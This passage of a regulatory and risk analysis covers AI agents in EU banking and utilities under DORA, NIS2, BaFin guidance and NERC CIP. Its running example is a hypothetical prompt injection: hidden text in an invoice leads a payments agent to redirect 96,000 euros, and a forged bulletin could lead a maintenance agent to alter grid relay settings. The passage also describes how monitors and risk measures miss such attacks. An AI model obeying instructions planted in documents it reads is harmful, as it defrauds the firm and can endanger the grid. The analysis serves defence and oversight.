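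The paper also derives a test for when detection and recovery cannot be enough. A bank should take away an agent's ability to perform an irreversible action if

θ × min{1, p / (1 − τ)} > L

Here θ is the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, and p is the probability of such a loss under the worst attacker the bank considers. The bank looks at the average loss in its worst cases, and τ sets how extreme those cases are, so 0.99 means the worst 1%. L is the highest average the bank will accept. In the paper's example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.6%, and τ is 0.99. The left side is then roughly $30,000, far above the limit L of $2,500.

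The proof assumes that human review can't stop the irreversible action. The authors acknowledge that if review blocks some share of these actions, the left side shrinks by the same share. The assumption is probably too pessimistic for the payments agent, because a clerk who phoned the supplier about its new account number might well prevent the fraud.

### Measuring risk from an agent's beliefs

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, starts from the agent's uncertainty about the world. A language model reads market data and gives a probability to each of four market conditions, from optimism to crisis. A statistical filter then combines these probabilities with the assumption that market conditions usually persist, so that one odd answer has less effect. The risk measure is

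BaR = H × (1 + D) × CVaR

H measures how uncertain the resulting beliefs are, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 when all the conditions seem equally likely. D (not the same D as in the reasoning monitor) measures how far the beliefs have moved since the previous day. CVaR is the average loss on the worst 5% of days in a recent 60-day window.

Dixon tested the measure on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large US companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A fixed rule turned the beliefs into a hypothetical position in the fund. The measure peaked between March and June 2025, during the turmoil over tariffs and the conflict between Israel and Iran. But the language model used no tools and made no trades, so the study tested a forecasting aid, not an agent with production access.

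To allow for safeguards, Dixon multiplies the risk by (1 − κ), where κ is the share of incidents they prevent. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, κ is 0.8 and a fifth of the risk remains.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Most of these methods learn from ordinary inputs, which limits their use against prompt injection. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026), by researchers at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, shows how much careful measurement can reveal. It reports a test in which a real language model classified the same borrower 100 times with each of several wordings. The rules in the prompt made the borrower medium risk, but with some wordings the model often answered "high". Telling it to review the figures did not reliably help.

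A bank can run this kind of test without seeing inside the supplier's model. But if a harmful response occurs once in 1,000 runs, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including it, and an attacker will search for the wording that produces it. The paper accepts that rare outcomes may go unseen and that nobody can test every wording, and it recommends controls while the system runs and continued validation after launch.

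A worse problem is that Belief-at-Risk can fall when an attack succeeds. Suppose the payments agent is deciding whether an invoice is genuine, its beliefs are steady, and the CVaR is 96,000 euros. If the agent is evenly split, H is 1 and the measure is 96,000 euros. If a well-written injection makes the agent 99% sure that the invoice is genuine, H falls to about 0.08 and the measure to about 7,800 euros. Dixon recognises that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky, but the formula doesn't reflect this. The paper leaves adversarial prompts to future work.

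Narayanan and Nagaraj require injection tests only for Tier 1. The payments agent would narrowly miss that tier. Even with the maximum impact score of 10, its autonomy score of 4 and a tool score of about 9.5 give it a total of 27.8. The formula counts what an agent can do but doesn't account for who writes the material it reads. A bank could correct this by assigning to Tier 1 any agent that reads outsiders' documents and can move money.

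The rest of their framework would also handle the hidden paragraph poorly. The graph relays information about a failure only after someone has found it, and an agent that passed its tests last month would still count as validated while it paid the attacker. Even if each of the 12 payments came from a separate run, those runs would be only 12 of the 100 in the monitor's average. The reasoning behind the payments, that a supplier has changed banks and is owed money, would resemble the reasoning in many legitimate cases. The authors describe attackers who know the approved pattern and stay close to it as an open problem, and they suggest testing for such attacks during validation.

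Nagaraj and Lee address attackers most directly. They name prompt injection as one of the main causes of extreme losses and ask a bank to choose controls that hold up against a range of attackers, taking into account what each attack would cost to mount. In their simulation, a moderate attack that worsened every factor at once exceeded all the bank's limits, by 1.5 to 2.3 times.

Using this method requires estimates of how often attacks on an agent will succeed and how much an attack costs. The paper calls making these estimates the main unsolved problem, because past frequencies are "exactly what a competent adversary works to invalidate". It also warns that reviewing one firm at a time misses shared weaknesses, since an injection that works on one bank's agent may work on every agent built on the same language model.

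The paper's test for removing an ability is less sensitive to bad estimates. With the paper's other values unchanged, the test favours removal whenever the probability of a catastrophic loss is above 0.05%, or one session in 2,000. A bank that cannot tell whether the true figure is 0.1% or 5% would therefore remove the ability in either case. The paper suggests handling such actions through a separate process outside the agent, with its own authorisation. The payments agent could still read invoices and prepare payments, but could no longer redirect a supplier's money by itself.

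## The case that DORA and NIS2 already cover agents

Whether an agent counts as a model matters much less in the European Union than in the United States, because DORA and NIS2 regulate computer systems. A bank in Frankfurt has legal duties for its payments agent whether or not the agent is classed as a model. People who take this view conclude that supervisors need to apply existing law to agents and that no new law is needed.

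The definitions support this reading. DORA uses NIS2's definition of a "network and information system", which includes any group of connected devices that processes digital data automatically under a program. It defines an "ICT asset" as any software or hardware in such a system (Article 3(7)). The agent's language model, the software around it and its connections to the email and payment systems all qualify as ICT assets.

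DORA, which the European Union adopted in December 2022, defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an asset, system, process or control (Article 3(16)). A language model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice fits that definition. DORA also defines "ICT risk" as any "reasonably identifiable circumstance" in the use of network and information systems that could compromise them or the work that depends on them (Article 3(5)). A bank could hardly argue today that prompt injection is not reasonably identifiable.

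### DORA's duties applied to the payments agent

Article 2 of DORA lists 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, payment institutions, insurers and trading venues. The smallest firms have lighter duties. A large bank's main duties on ICT risk are in Articles 5 to 14. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), a technical standard also in force, adds detail on matters such as logging, testing and software changes. Suppose the Frankfurt bank had worked through these duties before the invoice with the hidden paragraph arrived.

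Under Article 5, the bank's management body is ultimately responsible for managing ICT risk. It has to approve a resilience strategy and the level of ICT risk the bank will tolerate, provide a budget, and know enough about the technology to understand the risks. SR 26-2, by comparison, gives a board no specific duties. Board members in Frankfurt wouldn't normally approve a single agent in the accounts department, but they would have to set the risk tolerance that applies when others approve it. Article 6 also requires an independent control function for ICT risk and regular audits by people who understand ICT risk. These checks are close to the effective challenge that American banks apply to models, and in Frankfurt they also cover the agent.

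Article 8, on identification, requires the bank to list and classify the business functions that depend on ICT, the assets that support each function, and the links between those assets. A good inventory of the payments agent would show that the same program reads outsiders' documents and releases money, a combination that separate reviews can miss. However, a stranger's invoice is not one of the bank's assets, so the inventory could be accurate without showing who writes the text the agent reads. Article 8(2) partly fills this gap because it also requires the bank to identify all sources of ICT risk and assess the threats and vulnerabilities relevant to its assets.

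DORA also has stricter requirements for functions that the bank classifies as "critical or important", meaning roughly those whose failure would materially harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law (Article 3(22)). Paying the bank's own suppliers may well not qualify. A loss of 96,000 euros is small for a large bank, and paying a few invoices late wouldn't stop it from serving customers. Releasing customers' payments would be much more likely to qualify, even if the same agent did it. A bank can therefore guard an agent with broad permissions less closely because of the function it supports.

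Article 9, on protection, requires the bank to monitor and control its systems continuously, maintain high standards of data integrity and authenticity, and limit access to what approved work requires. The attacker's change to the supplier's account number was a clear loss of data integrity. The bank could have reduced the risk by removing hidden text from PDFs, by letting a different system change payee details, or by capping total payments to a newly changed account. Article 9 mentions none of these measures, but each would be a reasonable way to comply. A later section considers whether access limits can stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

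Article 9(4)(e) of DORA requires the bank to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to its ICT systems, which includes giving the agent a new instruction, a new tool or a higher payment limit. A new version of the language model should count too, so the bank would have to stay on a fixed version or get the supplier to promise advance notice. The register that Narayanan and Nagaraj propose would be a strict way to meet the article's requirement.

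Article 10 requires the bank to detect anomalous activity promptly, to set thresholds that trigger alerts, and to test its detection regularly. The alert suggested earlier, for payments that closely follow a change of account number, would fit these requirements well. But the bank decides what to treat as anomalous. A bank that watched only for failed logins and strange network traffic would have noticed nothing during the three-hour attack.

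Articles 11 and 12 cover continuity, including incident response plans, yearly tests of those plans, and backups. The plan for the payments agent would cover how staff suspend it, process invoices by hand and restore the supplier's real account number. These duties fit an outage better than an injected action, because the agent never stopped working and a backup can't recover the 96,000 euros. Article 11(2)(c) is the most useful part. It requires the bank to have containment measures suited to each type of incident. The agent paid out 8,000 euros every 15 minutes, so the loss depended largely on how quickly someone could suspend it.

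A bank that did all this well would probably have prevented the fraud, or stopped it after a payment or two, through design choices that DORA leaves to the bank. Another bank could have considered the same articles, documented everything and left the agent unchanged.

### BaFin's guidance on AI

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, explained in some detail how DORA applies to AI in its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (guidance on ICT risks from the use of AI in financial firms), published on 18 December 2025. BaFin describes the guidance as a voluntary aid that sets no supervisory expectations and gives no binding interpretation of DORA. BaFin drew partly on conversations with firms and may revise the text as the technology changes.

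*BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, calls BaFin's guidance non-binding but concludes that AI systems, especially language models, "must be fully embedded" in firms' existing arrangements for ICT governance, testing and suppliers. Both statements can be true because the obligation comes from DORA, whose articles a bank must comply with even if it ignores BaFin's suggestions.

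BaFin takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and treats such systems as a subset of DORA's network and information systems. It classes an AI system as a combination of ICT assets and infrastructure, and the model inside it as a software asset. It expressly sets aside the parts of the definition that concern autonomy and adaptability, along with the model's mathematics, data and validation. This avoids the American dispute about what a model is, but it also leaves out autonomy, the main difference between the payments agent and a program that sorts invoices into folders.

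The guidance links each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement, to existing provisions. The table shows a selection of these links, and "Reg." means Delegated Regulation 2024/1774.

| Stage | What BaFin describes | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | An AI strategy that the management body approves; training for managers and staff | DORA Arts 5 and 13 |
| Development and changes | Independent review, documented tests and a fallback for each change; records of model versions | Reg. Arts 16 and 17 |
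| Testing | Simulated attacks and stress tests, depending on how critical the system is | Reg. Art. 16; DORA Arts 24 and 25 |
| Operation | An inventory that includes models, software libraries and training data; logs of decisions; thresholds for misbehaviour | DORA Arts 8 and 10 |
| Failure and recovery | A place in the continuity plans, depending on how critical the system is | DORA Arts 11 and 12 |
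| Retirement | Permanent deletion of models and deactivation of old versions | Reg. Art. 8 |

Some of BaFin's remarks on language models would help the Frankfurt bank. BaFin notes that general-purpose models are harder to test than single-purpose software, and that suppliers may change them without announcement. Ordinary software can also become an AI system if it calls an outside model over a network, possibly without the bank planning it. If the bank doesn't check for such calls, its inventory may omit language models or even agents.

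BaFin discusses prompt injection in a case study about an assistant that helps staff write texts, emails and presentations. It explains that malicious prompts can force a language model into unplanned behaviour, for example by sending it to web pages with hidden instructions. It suggests tools that help users see why the model gave an answer, security training for staff, and research into which prompts cause which effects, followed by suitable restrictions.

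These measures make sense for an assistant, because a person reads its draft before anything happens. They would help much less with the payments agent, which processes routine invoices without review. Other suggestions in the case study apply better to the agent. BaFin mentions restricting language models in systems that support critical or important functions, isolating them from other systems, and requiring a person to check security-critical answers. To prevent poisoning, it also advises firms to vet any material they give a model as background knowledge. A bank can do that with its own handbook, but much less reliably with a new invoice from a company it barely knows.

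The case study compares three ways of hosting an assistant: on the firm's own hardware, in the firm's own part of a cloud service, or with the model's supplier, outside that part. Many agents use the third arrangement, and BaFin's main worry about it is that confidential data will flow to the supplier. BaFin suggests a filter that checks whether the text going to the model is confidential. A filter against prompt injection would have to check the same text for hostile instructions, which is harder.

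BaFin concludes that DORA contains sufficient requirements for an effective framework for managing the ICT risk of AI systems. This strongly supports the view that existing law is enough, but BaFin never discusses agents, and its conclusion covers AI systems as it defined them, with the question of autonomy set aside.

### The July 2026 statements on frontier AI

In July 2026 several European authorities issued documents to financial firms about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. These documents are almost entirely about attackers who use AI, rather than banks' own agents.

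On 7 July, the chair of the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the largest banks in the euro area, which the ECB supervises directly. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) writes that new models can find software flaws and produce working attacks at unprecedented speed. Buch describes DORA's requirements as still "highly relevant and valid" and asks each bank for an action plan by 31 October. In the short term, banks should prioritise faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers. Over a longer period, they should replace outdated systems and improve their ability to recover from attacks.

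The letter briefly discusses banks' own use of AI, mostly in an annex. Buch asks banks to review their risk appetite frameworks, which set out how much risk they will accept, so that the frameworks reflect risks "from the internal use of such models" as well as indirect exposure. Banks that use AI tools to defend themselves should validate the tools and keep them under human oversight. Some of the letter's general advice would also help with agents, such as continuously verifying service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people.

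The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, followed on 31 July with a joint statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026). It has ten numbered paragraphs and an annex of examples that adds no requirements. Paragraph 6 recommends inventories of all IT assets, including "AI/ML components". Paragraph 7 repeats the ECB's point about internal use almost word for word. Most of the rest is about finding weaknesses before AI-assisted attackers do, detecting intruders and recovering from attacks.

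Neither document mentions agents or prompt injection. The law firm Linklaters described the ECB's letter and the accompanying papers as responses to "AI-powered threats". One of those papers was a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the whole financial system. The ESRB was chiefly concerned that frontier models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term.

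A bank could carry out every short-term action in the ECB's letter and still pay the attacker, because faster patching doesn't stop a hidden paragraph that exploits no software flaw. The ESAs' annex comes closer in one example, where it warns of attacks that mimic legitimate behaviour and exploit trust. It suggests monitoring behaviour and granting permissions only while they are needed. The example is about unauthorised access, but both measures could also limit an agent that misuses its authorised access.

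The ESAs call DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" for dealing with risks from highly capable models, and describe the legal framework as "technology-neutral". This supports the general claim that DORA is not limited to older technology, but it is weak evidence that supervisors have considered what happens when a bank's own agent follows a stranger's instructions. The short sentence about internal use is important because it makes boards responsible for deciding how much of that risk to accept.

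### NIS2 and the maintenance agent

The same reasoning applies beyond finance under NIS2, which covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). It generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations. Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), large organisations in the most critical sectors, including electricity, are "essential", and most other covered organisations are "important". Some organisations are covered regardless of size, for instance if a disruption to their services could significantly affect public safety.

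NIS2 also covers banking, but DORA takes precedence there. Under Article 4 of NIS2, sector-specific EU laws apply instead if their requirements are at least equivalent, and Article 1(2) of DORA confirms that DORA is such a law. The Frankfurt bank therefore follows DORA instead of NIS2 on risk management and incident reporting.

A utility's obligations under NIS2 depend on its country, because the directive binds companies only through national laws. Member states had to pass those laws by 17 October 2024. Six weeks later, the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 member states for failing to fully transpose the directive (*The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2*, 2024).

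By July 2026 the Commission was still pursuing four of them: Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands. It took them to the EU's top court and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The Dutch parliament had by then approved a law or was about to. Around 8,000 organisations there face new duties, according to Telecompaper's *NIS2, CER laws to take effect in Netherlands from 15 August*. Ireland still had no law in late August, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines for failing to adopt EU* (2026).

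In the summer of 2026, a Spanish utility with the maintenance agent was still subject to older national rules, while a Dutch utility with an identical agent was becoming subject to the duties in NIS2.

The directive may also change. On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed targeted amendments to make NIS2 legally clearer, according to its announcement as relayed in Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law*. Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* shows the text with the changes proposed in a separate "Omnibus" of November 2025. The 2022 text applies until the EU adopts such proposals.

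The main security duty is in Article 21, which requires organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to their systems, including at least the ten items below. The right-hand column lists what each could mean for a Dutch utility running the maintenance agent.

| Article 21(2) | Required measure | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Policies on risk analysis and system security | An analysis that treats a forged bulletin as a route to the workstation |
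| (b) | Incident handling | A plan for closing the session and finding out what the agent changed |
| (c) | Business continuity and crisis management | Safe copies of device settings, and engineers who can work without the agent |
| (d) | Supply chain security | Checks on the vendors that send bulletins and on the model's supplier |
| (e) | Security when buying, developing and maintaining systems | Treatment of prompt injection as a known vulnerability |
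| (f) | Assessment of whether the measures work | Trial attacks with forged bulletins |
| (g) | Basic cyber hygiene and training | Staff who know that a document can misdirect the agent |
| (h) | Cryptography | Digital signatures that show who issued a bulletin |
| (i) | Staff security, access control and asset management | An entry in the asset list, and narrow permissions |
| (j) | Stronger authentication and secure communications, where appropriate | An engineer's confirmation before a session opens |

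The list fits the maintenance agent quite well. Signatures are particularly promising, because a utility buys its control equipment from a limited number of vendors and could refuse any bulletin that none of them had signed. The bank can't do the same with invoices from thousands of suppliers. Signatures would stop a convincing fake, but not an attacker who had broken into a vendor and could sign bulletins in its name. The agent also reads work orders, so the utility would need to protect those separately.

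NIS2's definition of a network and information system is wide enough to include the engineering workstation and the programmable devices connected to it, and Article 21 also requires a utility to protect the physical environment. A utility therefore can't meet the duty by securing only the office network where the agent runs.

But the ten items are little more than headings. The whole of item (b), for example, is "incident handling". Article 21(5) required the Commission to write detailed technical rules for cloud and data centre providers, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses, which it did in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The Commission may write similar rules for other sectors, such as utilities, but doesn't have to. The detailed rules might therefore bind the cloud company that hosts the maintenance agent,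 while the utility has only the headings, its national law and any advice from its regulator.

### How much injection risk is "appropriate"

Existing law does cover agents. Neither the bank in Frankfurt nor the Dutch utility could argue in its defense that its agent was outside the rules. However, the rules don't specify how much injection risk a firm may accept. NIS2 defines security as the ability of systems to resist harmful events "at a given level of confidence" (Article 6(2)). DORA uses the same definition, and neither law sets the level.

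Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers send the bank 200 invoices with hidden instructions in a year and its defences stop 98% of them. Four succeed, and if each costs 96,000 euros, the bank loses 384,000 euros. Under Article 6(8)(b) of DORA, the bank sets its own risk tolerance. That loss is within its limit if it tolerates 400,000 euros a year, but if it tolerates only 50,000 euros, its defences have to stop about 99.7% of the attacks.

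The bank could also cap payments to a newly changed account at 10,000 euros until someone has phoned the supplier. Four successful attacks would then cost at most 40,000 euros, even though the agent would be no better at resisting injection.

Supporters of the existing law can fairly reply that all security law is vague in this way. No article specifies how many stolen passwords a bank is allowed in a year, for example. But most familiar weaknesses have an accepted remedy, such as a patch, and an examiner can ask why the bank didn't use it. Prompt injection has no patch, and even good filters let some attacks through. NIS2 requires firms to take account of the "state-of-the-art", which one firm could read as allowing it to install a good filter and carry on, and another as a reason to withhold dangerous permissions from the agent.

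The supervisors' answer is proportionality. Article 4 of DORA ties a firm's duties to its size, its overall risk profile and the nature, scale and complexity of its business. The ESAs cite this article when they reject a one-size-fits-all approach. BaFin, for example, says that AI in critical or important functions needs more extensive controls than an assistant that is under full human supervision and plays no part in decisions. Article 21(1) of NIS2 adds to these factors the likelihood and severity of incidents, their effects on society and the economy, and the cost of the measures.

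A fixed standard would also have problems. If a rule required agents to resist 99% of injections, passing would depend on which attacks the tester chose, and an agent that drafts emails would face the same threshold as one that moves money. Proportionality avoids both problems, but it only establishes that greater risks need stronger controls, so a bank still can't use it to determine whether 98% is enough.

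Some of the factors also fit agents poorly. Size is a property of the firm, but the danger from an agent depends mainly on what it can do and whose text it reads. A small payment company could install the same payments agent as a large bank and lose the same 96,000 euros, which might ruin the smaller firm. A supervisor could use the company's "overall risk profile" to demand stricter controls, but only after learning that the agent existed and what it was allowed to do. Likelihood is also hard to apply. Nagaraj and Lee warn that attackers work to invalidate past frequencies, and this is as relevant to Article 21 as to their own formula.

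Severity is easier to judge, and for the maintenance agent it points towards strict controls under Article 21. A cautious utility might conclude that the only proportionate measure is to stop the agent from opening sessions on the workstation. Another might let it open them and rely on signed bulletins and an engineer's confirmation, and either utility could argue that it had complied.

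## The case for keeping agents away from grid and plant controls

Some grid security specialists argue that utilities should be required to keep agents from controlling the computers that run the power grid. The debate is mostly North American, because the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory there and have detailed rules about which people and software can reach those computers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards have no rules for language models, so how they apply to an agent depends on where it runs and what it can do.

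### The 15-minute test

The CIP standards protect the bulk electric system (BES), roughly the large power plants, high-voltage lines and the control centres that run them. A device counts as a "BES Cyber Asset" if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm part of that system within 15 minutes of when the device was needed or went wrong. This test, which FERC discussed in the Federal Register (2013), still determines what most of the standards cover.

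The test's inclusion of misuse matters for prompt injection, because an injected action misuses devices while leaving them in working order. The engineering workstation at a major substation would probably meet the test, because someone misusing it could alter a protective relay, the device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, and the line might trip within minutes. A server on the business network that only drafts work orders would not meet it, because nothing happens until a person acts on a draft.

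The maintenance agent falls between these cases if it runs on a business server and can open a session on the workstation. A literal reading of the test could include the server, because an attacker who misused the agent might reach a relay in well under 15 minutes. But the standards usually deal with an engineer's office laptop by controlling its connection to the protected network, and a utility would probably treat the agent's server the same way. A later section examines the network and account rules.

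The 2013 definition also left out devices connected for 30 days or less for maintenance or troubleshooting, such as a contractor's laptop running an agent. NERC now puts these in a separate category, "transient cyber assets", with its own rules.

Systems that pass the test receive a high, medium or low impact rating. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up* explains that each computer system is rated according to the physical site it serves. Systems at the largest control centres are typically rated high, those at major substations and large power plants medium, and the rest low. A utility must identify the sites that contain low-impact systems, but it doesn't have to list the systems themselves. It could therefore comply without recording that an agent can reach a workstation at a small wind farm.

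| Where the agent runs | What it can do | Likely position under NERC CIP |
|---|---|---|
| Business network | Draft work orders for an engineer | Outside |
| Business network | Open sessions on the workstation | Server probably outside; workstation and connection inside |
| Workstation at a high- or medium-impact site | Change device software and settings | Inside, with the full rules on people and software |
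| Workstation at a low-impact site | Change device software and settings | Inside, with much lighter rules |

The case in the last row is becoming more common. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most operational technology on the bulk grid now falls outside the high and medium ratings, and the share within them is still shrinking. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap*, a summary for the Texas regional body, names smaller solar, wind and battery sites as part of this growth. In March, FERC approved CIP-003-11, a new standard for low-impact systems (Federal Register, 2026). But NERC expects many basic controls over equipment lists, software and access to remain optional at these sites even under the new standard.

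### Background checks for a program

CIP-004 covers the people who have access to a utility's more important grid systems. Before giving someone electronic access, the utility has to check their background, provide security training and authorise the access. It also has to withdraw the access when they no longer need it. These steps make sense because a person's past is some guide to their future conduct, people can learn to recognise a suspicious request, and most people want to avoid prison.

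A criminal record check would reveal nothing about the maintenance agent, and the threat of prison would not deter it. Neither its past work nor its training reliably predicts how it would handle a forged bulletin.

An injection also defeats the purpose of the checks. CIP-004 requires vetting of the person who holds the access, but after a successful injection, the bulletin's unvetted author is effectively using the agent's access.

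A utility could instead treat the agent as a tool, like a script, used by an engineer who has passed the checks. That is reasonable if the engineer starts each session and watches it. But if the agent opens sessions unattended at night under the engineer's account, the records will attribute its work to the engineer. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. This would help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't make the agent more trustworthy.

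### Software that changes without a change

CIP-010 requires a utility to record a baseline for each important system, including its operating system, installed programs and security patches. The utility must approve any change from the baseline and check that the change has not weakened the system's security.

Suppose the maintenance agent's software runs on the workstation and sends text to a language model in the supplier's cloud. The software belongs in the baseline, but the model isn't installed on the workstation, so the baseline wouldn't change when the supplier updated the model. The utility could fix this by adding the model's version to the baseline. CIP-013, covered in a later section, deals with suppliers more directly.

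A forged bulletin is harder to handle this way because it changes no software. The agent and the workstation would still match their baselines on the morning of the attack.

Baselines are better at revealing what an agent has done. If the agent installed unapproved software on a relay, a later comparison should show it. If it only raised the current at which the relay disconnects a line, the comparison might show nothing, because a baseline mainly records software, not protection settings. In either case, the comparison would not prevent the action. A later section discusses whether the utility would have to report the action under CIP-008.

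The rules on both people and software are changing. In Order No. 919, published in the Federal Register (2026) in March, FERC approved new versions of 11 CIP standards, including CIP-004-8 and CIP-010-5. NERC revised them mainly for virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. Change control will no longer rest on baselines alone. The new approach may suit a remotely hosted model better than a fixed list of installed programs does.

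The new versions become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the next calendar quarter after 24 months have passed from the order's effective date. Utilities may adopt them early on one of three dates, the first of which fell in late November 2026. The older versions still apply to any utility that has not adopted the new ones.

### The argument from auditing and fixing

In February 2026 the grid security blogger Tom Alrich described a discussion among well-known people in the field about how to expand the CIP standards to allow AI. Some wanted something like a revised CIP-004 that would let agents receive access as people do. Alrich's reply, *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, published on Energy Central, gives the clearest argument for excluding agents.

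Alrich starts from the premise that people normally accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before they use it and can trust the supplier to fix serious problems or warn them if it can't. Email meets both conditions well enough, even though phishing is common. When researchers found a severe flaw in log4j, a software component used in a huge number of products, customers could expect each developer to fix the flaw or say that it couldn't.

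Alrich argues that language models fail both conditions. Nobody can read a language model the way an auditor can read the rules of an older "expert system", which engineers build from interviews with specialists. A supplier can block one harmful response without knowing whether the same problem will return in a slightly different form. Alrich concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, and that nobody should rewrite CIP-004 to treat agents as vetted people.

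The point about fixes is strong, since prompt injection has no dependable fix. The point about auditing is weaker, because Alrich says the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent will never invent an emergency and disconnect a line, and no engineer or conventional program offers that either. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any single large line or power plant, partly because people and equipment fail.

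The grid already contains some opaque equipment. The CIP standards allow exceptions for devices that can't meet particular requirements, and the new versions let a utility decide that a system lacks the necessary capability. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few adjustable settings. FERC accepted this approach in its order in the Federal Register, but told NERC to set clear criteria, require utilities to report each exception and the protection they used instead, and send FERC yearly totals. A regulator that accepts black boxes on these terms could in principle accept an agent too.

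But an old relay behaves much the same way every time, and no stranger can redirect it by writing a document. An attacker could also send one forged bulletin to every utility that uses the same agent. Operators can plan around a single unexpected disconnection, but perhaps not around 20 at once. The risk of such an attack is a better reason to exclude agents than the demand for certainty, because it explains why an agent that makes fewer mistakes than an engineer could still be more dangerous.

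Alrich doesn't object to an agent that advises an authorised person. Such an agent has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes, so the CIP requirements don't apply to it, and Alrich sees little security risk unless the person follows it blindly. That may understate the risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can miss safety information that the AI missed, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

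### What governments and NERC advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their principles for AI in operational technology with seven other agencies, including security bodies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The four voluntary principles are to understand the risks of AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

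The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can make up plausible but false information. The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm, for example to workers or equipment. Choosing when a relay should disconnect a line would often be a safety decision, while sorting vendor bulletins by date would not.

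For other kinds of control, the guidance is more flexible. It advises utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that a problem can grow before operators notice it. When AI changes control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, independent sensor readings and points where a person steps in. They also want a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

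The agencies prefer network designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant. The maintenance agent, as described so far, goes against this advice whenever it opens a session. The agencies' example is a maintenance system that can only read plant data, predicts when equipment will need downtime, and makes recommendations to staff.

A utility could redesign the maintenance agent to compare each bulletin with an exported list of equipment and draft an update. The draft would go through the utility's normal approval process, and an engineer would open the session to apply it. A forged bulletin could still lead to a bad draft, but the agent could no longer apply it.

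NERC has issued less advice on agents. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations set no requirements and came before most utilities' work with agents, so it is now mainly of historical interest. NERC's January 2026 roadmap covers security risks in general. NERC began with 34 risks, asked the industry to rank them in July 2025 and fully assessed 22. Attacks on AI tools ranked 21st, above only "regulatory lag", with a score of 4.5, compared with 10.3 for supply chain attacks.

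The ranking is weak evidence that agents are safe. NERC's scenario involves poisoned training data, which makes an automatic voltage system move transformer settings back and forth until some customers lose power. It doesn't involve an agent or a forged document, and planting text in a bulletin is probably much easier than corrupting training data. The likelihood score also depends partly on past incidents, so a new kind of attack tends to get a low score at first. NERC treats the scores as rough categories.

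None of the roadmap's recommendations is specifically about AI. The most relevant one would speed up work on standards for outside cloud services, which many agents rely on to reach their language models.

### Graded autonomy

Murali Bisa, who designs AI systems for utilities, would let AI do more than advise. In T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, Bisa argues that utilities need AI to manage an increasingly complex grid, as some face requests to connect 20 gigawatts or more of new demand. Bisa proposes five levels of autonomy and assigns most of them to specific uses.

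| Level | Who acts | Uses Bisa would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People only | Fully manual operation |
| 1 | A person, on the AI's advice | Spotting anomalies; reducing unnecessary alarms |
| 2 | The AI prepares an action and a person approves it | Switching plans for local networks; sending out repair crews |
| 3 | The AI acts and a person can override it | Approved scenarios for isolating a fault and restoring power |
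| 4 | The AI alone | None on any system connected to the bulk grid |

Alrich would accept Level 1, and both writers reject Level 4 on the bulk grid, so they disagree about the middle levels. The case for Level 3 is speed. When a tree brings down a local line, software can isolate the damaged section and reconnect other customers sooner than if a person had to approve each switch. Engineers can also restrict the software to scenarios they have checked in advance, so the AI would have a short list of permitted actions.

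Bisa's proposal, though, also forbids any direct path from AI systems back to control networks and says that recommendations should go only to operators. It isn't clear how an AI system could act at Level 3 under that rule. The AI could select from a few approved switching plans, and conventional software could check the choice and carry it out, but the choice would still need some path to that software.

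Few utilities could use Level 3 soon. According to Bisa, fewer than 50 of more than 3,000 US utilities have a full version of the management software that coordinates this kind of fault restoration. The work also happens mostly on local distribution networks, which largely fall outside the CIP standards, so NERC would have little authority over the work in which the proposal gives AI the most freedom.

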